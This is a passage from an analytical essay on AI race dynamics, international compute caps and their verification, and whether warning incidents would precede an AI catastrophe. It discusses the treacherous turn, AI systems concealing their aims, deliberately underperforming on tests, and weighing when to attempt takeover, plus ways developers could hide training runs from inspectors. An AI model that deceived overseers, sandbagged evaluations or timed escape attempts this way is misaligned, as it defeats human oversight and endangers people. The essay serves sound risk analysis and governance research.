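| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams do not know their abilities. Teams that do know may discover that the race is close, or that they are too weak to win without taking risks. Adding teams increases the danger except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters far more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

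These percentages are not forecasts, and the model assumes that one team's safety work never helps another. Dropping that assumption could change the advice. In 2022, Grace gave an example in which half of a developer's safety work also protects its rival. The rival puts everything into speed, and AI that nobody has made safe has a 7% chance of causing doom. The developer still does best to put all its effort into safety, even though it gives up any chance of finishing first, because it is better off if the rival wins fairly safely than if it wins unsafely itself. This works only if the rival uses the safety research, so a developer who follows the advice should publish what it learns.

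### A game with two developers

Armstrong and colleagues assume that everyone is racing. A simpler game can show when racing makes sense. Two developers each decide whether to build AGI or hold back. Without any risk of catastrophe, each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1. A catastrophe subtracts 10 from each developer's payoff, whoever caused it, so each 10 percentage points of risk lowers both expected payoffs by 1. The numbers are illustrative.

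Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 5% with one builder and 10% with two. One developer's payoffs are then:

| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Build | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

Each developer does better by building, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back achieves little unless someone can enforce it, because each side gains by breaking it.

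Now raise the chance of catastrophe to 15% with one builder and 20% with two:

| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Build | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

Each developer now does best by copying the other. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. If both developers hold back, neither has a reason to change its choice. The same is true if both build, although both are then worse off than if both held back.

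Which of these happens depends on how much the developers trust each other to hold back. If a developer gives its rival a probability q of holding back, then holding back is worth 3q − 0.5(1 − q) on average and building is worth 2.5q, so holding back is better when q is more than one half. Two developers that fear a catastrophe equally will therefore choose differently if one is 60% confident that its rival will hold back and the other is 40% confident.

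The two developers may also disagree about the danger. If one believes the lower risks and the other believes the higher ones, the optimist builds regardless. The worried developer expects this and builds too, because building gives it 0 and holding back gives it −0.5, so one optimist is enough to start a race. If the other developer is determined to build, the worried one would hold back only if joining in added more than 10 percentage points to the risk. For example, if the risk were 15% with one builder and 30% with two, building would give it −1.

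Which game the developers are playing therefore depends on their beliefs about risk and trust. A convincing warning could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by raising both sides' estimates of the danger, but each side would still need a reason to trust the other.

Neither developer counts the harm to anyone else. In this game, a developer whose rival holds back is better off building as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. If the developer counted the harm to other people and put the loss from a catastrophe at 100, the limit would be 1%. Grace makes the same point about real companies in Time, arguing that whether Meta beats Microsoft may hardly matter to most people but matters a great deal to researchers and investors who hope for fame and fortune.

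### Money and rivalry in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. Its share sale raised a record $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (2026). The shares rose 17% on their first day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026). Investors bought the shares despite worries about an AI bubble, public hostility to AI and the prospect of tougher regulation.

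Anthropic is unprofitable under standard accounting rules, but Ortutay reports that its leases and other contracts commit it to spending $900 billion on compute and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within a year. To meet such commitments, a company needs revenue or new investors, so it would find it hard to stop making better models. In 2026, several company leaders called for a slower pace, but a chief executive who paused alone would still have bills to pay and could lose customers to a competitor. A law that bound every company would remove the risk of losing customers this way, but the companies would still have to pay their bills.

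American officials also worry about losing to China. The US has a very large lead in hardware. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that the working chips matched about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a standard unit for comparing AI chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They expect the site to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

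Two data centres are too few to compare two countries, but national estimates of compute also show a wide gap. The writer Dan Wang puts American compute at roughly seven times China's in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. China is much closer in model quality, where Wang estimates that American companies lead by six to nine months. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are also some months behind the frontier. If that gap holds, an American company that stopped alone would delay the spread of a new ability by only months.

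Wang concludes that Americans must overcome their fears of AI if they want to pull ahead. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, thinks the United States has room to slow down, because its advantage is compute rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, the country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, and so make up lost time. The argument would weaken if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips and American companies could not.

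How the lead is measured matters because, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. The American lead in compute leaves plenty of room for caution. But a lead of six to nine months would be shorter than the longer pauses in Bostrom's proposal, and those pauses would come when rivals had the most reason to hurry.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to strengthen the whole AI industry, from chips to applications, rather than aim for AGI. Chinese companies may have different goals from officials, and officials could change their minds. But if Chan is right, American developers who race to build AGI because of China may be giving the Chinese government a reason to pursue it too.

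### Is general AI inevitable?

Others besides Mechanize also think the outcome is already settled. In 2019 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the *New York Times* that "technology happens because it is possible", paraphrasing the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress, say that nobody can stop it. A more careful version of the argument is that AGI would be so useful, and so many people will eventually be able to attempt it, that someone will succeed even if most hold back. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would let more people try.

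The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) that technology exists because people decide to make it. The computing power to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was available more than a decade before OpenAI used it, but nobody knew whether the effort would be worthwhile. Lovely also points out that the United States built the atomic bomb because it mistakenly believed Germany was ahead. The historian Philip Zelikow thinks it possible that nobody would have built one otherwise. His claim is hard to test, and Britain and the Soviet Union had started their own work on the bomb before the war ended.

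Lovely concedes that people might build AGI at some point in the coming millennia, which is a much weaker claim than saying it will arrive soon whatever anyone does. He thinks it matters a great deal whether it takes five years or a hundred. The history of abandoned technologies doesn't refute the careful argument for inevitability, but that argument doesn't establish when AGI will arrive, so it is no objection to a ten-year pause.

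Critics also think that talk of an inevitable race helps to cause one. The two-developer game shows how this could happen. At the higher levels of risk, each developer holds back if it thinks its rival will probably do the same, so convincing both that the other is certain to build would start a race that neither wanted. At the lower levels of risk, such talk makes no difference, because each developer does better by building whatever its rival does. The critics' point is therefore strongest for developers who already fear a catastrophe.

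Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what would be wise. She imagines several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Other cities' participation is not a good reason to join in. However, a city that left its horse outside would be safe from the soldiers, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people in countries that hadn't built the AI. In the game, a developer that holds back alone still gets −0.5. Grace's comparison gives a good reason not to race blindly, but it doesn't show that one country can protect itself by abstaining.

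A government can stop a race between companies on its own territory, because it can change what they gain by building. Lovely notes that governments care about jobs and social stability as well as growth, and that large majorities of Americans have told pollsters they don't want superhuman AI. Frontier training is also so expensive that a rule covering only runs above $100 million would not affect small companies. No authority can change the incentives of the United States and China in the same way. Each would have to believe the other was holding back, and after decades of mistrust neither is likely to take the other's word for it.

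## Could an agreement to stop be checked and enforced?

An agreement between the two countries would need a way for each to catch the other cheating. Most proposals for a halt limit compute, because inspectors can count computer chips.

### Why proposals limit compute

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ of these a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 8,000 H100s for a year or 95,000 for a month. With their cooling, 95,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes.

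Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Huawei has its own designs but makes far fewer chips. Inspectors could therefore count most new AI chips by watching a few factories. Better training methods would be harder to monitor, because a researcher can work one out on a laptop and email it to a colleague.

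Large data centres are also visible from space, although satellite photographs can't show what the chips are computing. Epoch AI's rough estimate for the Inner Mongolia site is enough to show that the site could train a frontier model within a few months.

### From registration to penalties

Enforcing a limit would begin with a register of AI chips. Chip makers would report who bought each chip, and owners would report every sale or move. Older chips would be harder to register than new ones, because companies already own millions of them and smugglers have moved some across borders. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

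Developers would then declare each large training run before starting it, giving the site, the purpose and the planned compute. Inspectors could compare the declaration with the number of chips and the electricity bill. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 H100s should take about three days, so a company that declared one and then kept the site at full power for a month would have to explain the extra usage.

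A company might claim that its chips were serving customers, so inspectors would also have to check the work itself. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed a way to do this. Each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and rerun small parts of the work to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. They wouldn't need to check many chips. If a banned run used 1% of a site's chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The method works only if owners can't tamper with the fingerprints, and it can't find chips that nobody registered.

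Companies also have secrets to protect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic showed METR internal evidence but kept the right to redact the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. An American company would worry much more about a Chinese inspector than about METR. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have. That would be a useful trial of inspection, but a treaty would need inspectors whom a company couldn't turn away.

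The last step is punishing violators. A government can fine a company, cut off its supply of chips or prosecute its managers, and bills before the US Congress would let officials block dangerous models. Against another country, the usual tools are sanctions and export bans. In the two-developer game with the lower risks, breaking a deal raised a developer's payoff from 3 to 3.5, so a penalty worth 1 would deter it if the chance of getting caught was above one half. A government that expected AGI to bring lasting military dominance might see far more to gain from breaking a deal, and perhaps no trade sanction would deter it.

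### Aguirre's caps and MIRI's draft treaty

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to set two limits on AI that would stay in place unless they later agreed to raise them. His essay *Close the Gates* (2024) proposed capping the total compute used to train a neural network and the speed at which the network runs. A longer version, published in 2025, set the caps at 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running. Aguirre estimated that a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text at human speed. The second cap would therefore still allow a model of that size to work at least 10,000 times as fast as a person.

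Aguirre thinks people can get nearly all the benefits they want from AI within such limits. *The choice before us*, the closing chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the caps would hold general ability at about the human level and leave room for an enormous AI industry. He suggests enforcing the caps with controls built into the chips, which could stop working unless their owners kept renewing a coded permission.

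MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is much stricter. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and let inspectors monitor them. Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a registered facility. (Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.) People could keep using current AI. If a country seemed to be building superintelligence, the others could respond with sanctions and, in the extreme case, with sabotage or military strikes on its data centres.

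New information from Anthropic makes Aguirre's training cap look too high. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he considers compute a poorer guide to progress than outsiders assume. Anthropic now favours starting regulation at 10²⁵ FLOP. Aguirre wanted to prevent neural networks that outperform nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks, but developers could use ten times as much compute as most of these Claude models needed and still not reach his cap.

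MIRI's limit, about a twentieth of the compute GPT-4 required, would have stopped them. A lower cap gives more protection from dangerous models, but it is harder to police because cheating is easier to hide. About 1,000 H100s can reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. They draw less than two megawatts and would fit on one floor of an ordinary building, where satellites would not pick them out.

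On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring compute, because chips outside the monitored data centres may become dangerous sooner than expected. Another user replied that McCandlish had spoken only of most of the released models, so Anthropic's most capable models may have used more compute.

### How a fixed cap erodes

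Better training methods let developers do more with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, then after two years developers can stay under a fixed cap and train a system that would originally have needed nine times the cap (3 × 3).

Threefold is close to the estimate that Epoch AI researchers published in 2024. They studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it would halve three times in two years, so a model trained at the cap could then match one that earlier needed eight times as much compute.

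The rate has probably risen since. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that it was about fourfold a year, which gives a factor of 16 after two years. McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate measures ability, not compute, but the last row of this table assumes that the halving time has also fallen by half, from eight months to four.

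| Compute needed for a given ability | Fall per year | Gain under a fixed cap after two years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.3 times | 7.8 years |
| Halves every 8 months | 2.8-fold | 8 times | 4.4 years |
| Halves every 6 months | 4-fold | 16 times | 3.3 years |
| Halves every 5 months | 5.3-fold | 28 times | 2.8 years |
| Halves every 4 months | 8-fold | 64 times | 2.2 years |

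MIRI's limit might therefore prevent the training of models like those of 2026 for two to eight years. Some of those models used much less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so models like them could be trained within the limit sooner.

The calculation may overstate the problem for a low cap, since many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. Developers limited to small models would miss some of the gains estimated from frontier training runs. But they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that worked well at the size the treaty allowed.

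Governments could keep lowering the cap. To offset an eight-month halving time, they would have to cut it from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.25 × 10²³ within two years. But 16 H100s could perform that much computation in seven or eight months, so governments would also have to lower the number of chips that people could own without registering them, and inspectors would soon be looking for equipment that a small business might own.

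MIRI's draft would instead slow the erosion by banning research into more efficient training, along with work that would make the treaty harder to verify. Such a ban is much harder to police than a limit on chips. Inspectors could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, but a new method may first exist as a few lines of code. According to the 2025 draft, the plan would work if governments adopted it then, though new methods could weaken it.

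### Other ways around a cap

A developer could try to hide a training run by spreading it over many sites. Chips in a training run normally exchange data constantly, which is one reason companies put them in the same building. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a small language model on eight separate groups of chips that communicated about 500 times less than usual. If splitting the work did not make training less efficient, 60 groups of 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. MIRI's draft would treat chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to discover that the chips were working together. With 60 sites, many more people would also have to keep the secret.

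Models can also gain ability while they run. A model may solve harder problems if it reasons for longer, makes many attempts and picks the best, or works in a team of agents. A cap on training compute alone doesn't limit any of these methods. Aguirre's speed limit covers some of them, but a developer could get around it by dividing a task among many slower copies, unless the rules counted the copies as one system.

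A secret state project would be the most serious breach, because a government can hide a data centre inside a military base and keep inspectors out of its own chip factories. The project would still need power, cooling and skilled staff, any of which might reveal it. But the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for years despite its huge staff, and a secret AI project might need far fewer people and could finish its work within months.

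A treaty also could not withdraw the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and those people can improve them. Sixteen H100s could give such a model another 10²³ FLOP of training, MIRI's limit, in about six months. The largest models need several expensive chips just to run, so controlling chips would reduce their use but not end it.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit ability

OpenAI wants developers to agree on a limit that tracks ability more closely than a compute limit does. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

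The suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Testers take a passage the model hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the model's loss is L = −(ln p₁ + ... + ln p_N)/N, and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words.

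*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), had argued for this measure eight days earlier and published the company's own scores. Pachocki suggested that developers promise not to cross a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet some definite milestone. More efficient pretraining would make a cap on compute less effective, but not this limit, because a developer with better methods would reach it sooner. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred the measure to compute for this reason.

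But perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success at tasks such as writing code. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many ability tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

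| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A cap on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a cap could have missed most of the company's progress in that time. But pretraining has improved quickly since then, and a cap would slow that improvement.

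In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. He estimated how the ability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, depended on release date and perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behave the same way, a cap would slow progress by at most half (plausible range: a quarter to two thirds). Ivanov doubts that the result transfers neatly, and developers under a cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning than they did in his data.

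Kaplan expects the same shift and thinks it would be dangerous. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that reinforcement learning may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

He also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a crude example. A model that never uses the letter Z assigns zero probability to any word containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might struggle to spot subtler ones. They would also have to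 score every company's models on the same text, since each developer currently uses its own.

Even so, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think companies could improve an imperfect standard over time. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better methods during the pause and use them all at once when it ended, or that someone would steal the methods. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too, which raises the same policing problem as MIRI's draft.

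Kaplan prefers to track a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors inside each company to check the figures. This would catch gains from reinforcement learning, but a model that recognised a test might deliberately do badly on it. OpenAI's plan also has no means of enforcement yet. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, anyone to check compliance or any penalty for breaking the rules.

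### The comparison with nuclear inspection

In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that superintelligence might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that they wanted regulators to focus on the most powerful systems and leave much weaker ones alone.

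Enriched uranium resembles advanced chips in that few plants can make it and inspectors can count it, seal it and film the rooms that hold it. Inspectors confirmed in the early 1990s that South Africa had dismantled its bombs, but in the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002, and although other countries knew about the breach, they did not stop it from testing a bomb four years later.

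AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material in several ways. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics. Most power stations use uranium far below weapons grade, whereas the same chips can run a chatbot or train a banned model. Enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth years later, but a chip keeps no such trace of past work unless someone has built in a way to record it. A thief could also copy a stolen model without limit, but couldn't multiply stolen uranium.

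The politics of a halt to AGI would also differ from those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their bombs and directed most inspections at everyone else. A halt would have to bind the United States and China, so a closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range land-based missiles. Each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The arrangement worked while both wanted it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. Unlike AI, the missiles were not a commercial product with millions of customers.

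Inspectors would also have much less time to react than nuclear inspectors do. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month. A company with 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's training limit in three days, so monthly visits would be too infrequent. Inspectors would need equipment that monitored the chips continuously, and governments would have to decide beforehand who could order a shutdown.

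## Should we expect near misses before a disaster?

A government that expects a frightening accident before any catastrophe may put off hard decisions until one happens. Whether waiting is safe depends on how the first dangerous AI systems behave. People will probably catch some of them if they are clumsy, but if the systems can judge when they are strong enough to win, the first serious attempt may succeed.

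### Why people may never agree that danger is close

Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms draws on experiments in which students reported smoke 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back mostly because they fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm removes this fear even though most alarms are false.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nothing short of AGI itself would serve as a fire alarm for AGI. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Most researchers know less than the leading team does, and they tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work is with current tools. Any milestone can also be explained without assuming progress toward general intelligence. When a computer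 beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude either that machines were becoming more intelligent or that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought.

Yudkowsky expected signs, but he thought people would always be able to argue about them. He has been right so far about the signs of AGI's arrival. He predicted that shortly before the end, sceptics would still be listing things AI could not do, such as writing computer science papers. AI systems now prove famous conjectures, but the announcements in September 2026 that AGI had arrived did not settle whether it had.

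It is easier to agree that an accident has happened than that AGI has arrived, because an accident leaves damage that investigators can examine. The essay therefore gives more reason to doubt that people will agree on what a near miss means than to doubt that one will happen. By 2025 Yudkowsky was fairly open to the possibility of accidents. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for his book with Soares, answers "Maybe". Yudkowsky and Soares expect any clear AI disaster to involve a system much weaker than superintelligence. People could then blame whoever misused it, or decide that it failed because it wasn't clever enough.

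The same website's *The Lemoine Effect* gives a reason why early warnings might spoil later ones. Blake Lemoine was a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early, others rightly dismiss it, and it is then hard to raise again once the technology has caught up. There are probably exceptions. Models had been escaping from test environments in minor ways for some time before July 2026, but according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, that month's attack on Hugging Face still caused international concern.

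### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's argument is about the behaviour of AI systems and would apply even if people were perfectly alert. If a system has different aims from its developers and understands that they would retrain it or shut it down if they found out, its best plan is to cooperate while they can still stop it. Cooperation earns it trust and wider access to computers and money, and it acts on its own aims only once it is too strong for anyone to stop. Bostrom calls this "the treacherous turn" in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Testing gives little protection, because a system that is waiting to act would behave like a safe one in the tests.

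His story does include accidents. A driverless truck crashes and a military drone kills civilians. Investigators blame poor judgement, engineers build smarter systems, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, which stops being true, disastrously, above some level of ability. In this story, a long record of near misses makes people more confident just as AI is becoming more dangerous.

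A treacherous turn can happen without a long deception. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives good advice, earns money, and behaves better as it becomes more capable, until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. A system might also fail on purpose, in a way that reassured the engineers who examined it. Being shut down would not set back its goals if the engineers then trusted a successor that shared them.

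In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published on Cold Takes, AI researcher and forecaster Ajeya Cotra applied similar reasoning to models that learn from human feedback. Such training rewards a model for behaviour that looks good to people. A model that understands this can score well by behaving safely wherever people might catch it misbehaving, but the training gives it no reason to behave safely once people have lost control. Cotra thought an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced ahead, this kind of training produced very powerful systems, and developers took only fairly basic precautions.

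Bostrom's argument depends on the order in which abilities develop. To carry out a treacherous turn, a system must be able to seize control, hide its intentions and estimate its own chances. If it becomes good at hiding and estimating before it can seize control, there may be no failed attempts, even if every ability improves smoothly. Sailors planning a mutiny usually keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined, so the captain doesn't see a series of small mutinies. But a system that overestimates its chances will act too soon.

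### Very fast gains in ability

Warnings are also less likely if AI improves very quickly. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that only a "very narrow range" of ability lies between systems too weak to frighten people and systems too capable to fail. He added that a system within that range would probably know it and wait. He gave about a 5% chance that a system with little to gain from waiting would gamble on a 1% chance of success and get partway.

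Faster progress shortens the time systems spend in this range. Suppose systems within it make one attempt a month on average, at random times. If AI takes two years to pass through the range, we should expect about 24 attempts. If it takes two weeks, there is about a 60% chance that no system makes an attempt before systems become too capable to fail.

One respondent to Kokotajlo disputed that the range is narrow. It may be narrow if a warning has to be an attempt to conquer a country, but a system needs much less ability to kill many people or do something that frightens those who hear about it. The respondent also thought there was only a 10–20% chance that every dangerous system would want to take over, and expected AI employees to embezzle money and AI assistants to threaten their users long before that.

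So far AI has improved gradually enough for people to follow its progress, with developers releasing a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last. METR found that progress at Anthropic recently accelerated to roughly twice its earlier pace, which halves the time available for near misses but doesn't eliminate it. The public sees less of this progress than developers do, because developers test their strongest models internally before releasing them. Gradual improvement also doesn't guarantee gradual harm, since, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

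### Why clumsy attempts might come first

The first system to attempt a takeover is unlikely to be the best at it. Suppose many systems are secretly preparing to seize control, and each needs ten years. Their estimates of the time they need are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years, and each system acts when its estimated time is up. With 1,000 systems, the first will act after about three and a half years, on average. With ten, the first will act after about seven years, and with three, after a little over eight. The first to act is the one that most underestimates the time it needs, and a system that forecasts badly probably has other weaknesses.

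Real systems would not all appear at once, because developers build weaker ones first, giving those a head start. A cautious system could allow for its own errors and wait until it was nearly certain of winning, but every system would have to be that cautious to prevent early failures. This argument for expecting near misses fails if abilities improve so quickly that a later, better system is ready before any early one acts.

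AI abilities are also uneven. A system might be very good at hacking but very bad at predicting how people will react. Another reply to Kokotajlo describes a hypothetical AI that destroys its own data centre because it doesn't understand that it is a program running there. Such a system could do a lot of damage and still fail to achieve its goal.

Developers also replace their models often, which may give a system a reason to act early. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of success if it acts today and would have a 90% chance in a year if it were still in use, but its developer will replace it before then with probability r. Waiting gives it a 0.9(1 − r) chance of success, so acting now is better only if r is more than 89%. If waiting would raise its chance only to 20%, acting now is better if r is more than 50%. Today's models mostly stop learning when training ends, so waiting might gain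 them trust and access but not much ability. A system that expects its replacement to share its goals has less reason to act early.

The effect of running many copies of a model is harder to judge. Thousands of copies in different situations create thousands of opportunities for one to act rashly. But copies of one model share its judgement, so if one decides to wait, the others probably will too. Training a frontier model is so expensive that most organisations will use one of a few models or imitate them. A million AI agents may therefore include only a handful of independent decision-makers, and the agents might all act together.

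### The odds of a warning

A simple model combines some of these considerations. Suppose that AI systems make a series of attempts to escape human control permanently. Each attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, people notice with probability d. Each attempt therefore has three possible outcomes:

- It succeeds, with probability p.
- It fails and people notice, with probability (1 − p)d.
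- It fails and nobody notices, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d).

After an unnoticed failure, nothing has changed and another attempt follows. The chance that a noticed failure comes before the first success is therefore (1 − p)d / [p + (1 − p)d], where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that a failure is noticed.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (p) | People notice 5% of failures | People notice 50% | People notice all |
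|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 82% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 5% | 10% |

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an average of nine fail before one succeeds. If people notice half of the failures, they get 4.5 warnings on average and have an 82% chance of at least one. If they notice only one failure in twenty, that chance falls to 31%, even though the systems fail just as often. If a system waits to act until its chance of success is 90%, the chance of a warning is only 5% even when people notice half of the failures.

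If the first attempt has probability p of succeeding, even perfect monitoring can't raise the chance of a warning above 1 − p. Better monitoring therefore helps a lot against clumsy systems but much less against patient ones. Developers would have to discover a patient system's aims before it acted.

### What the model leaves out

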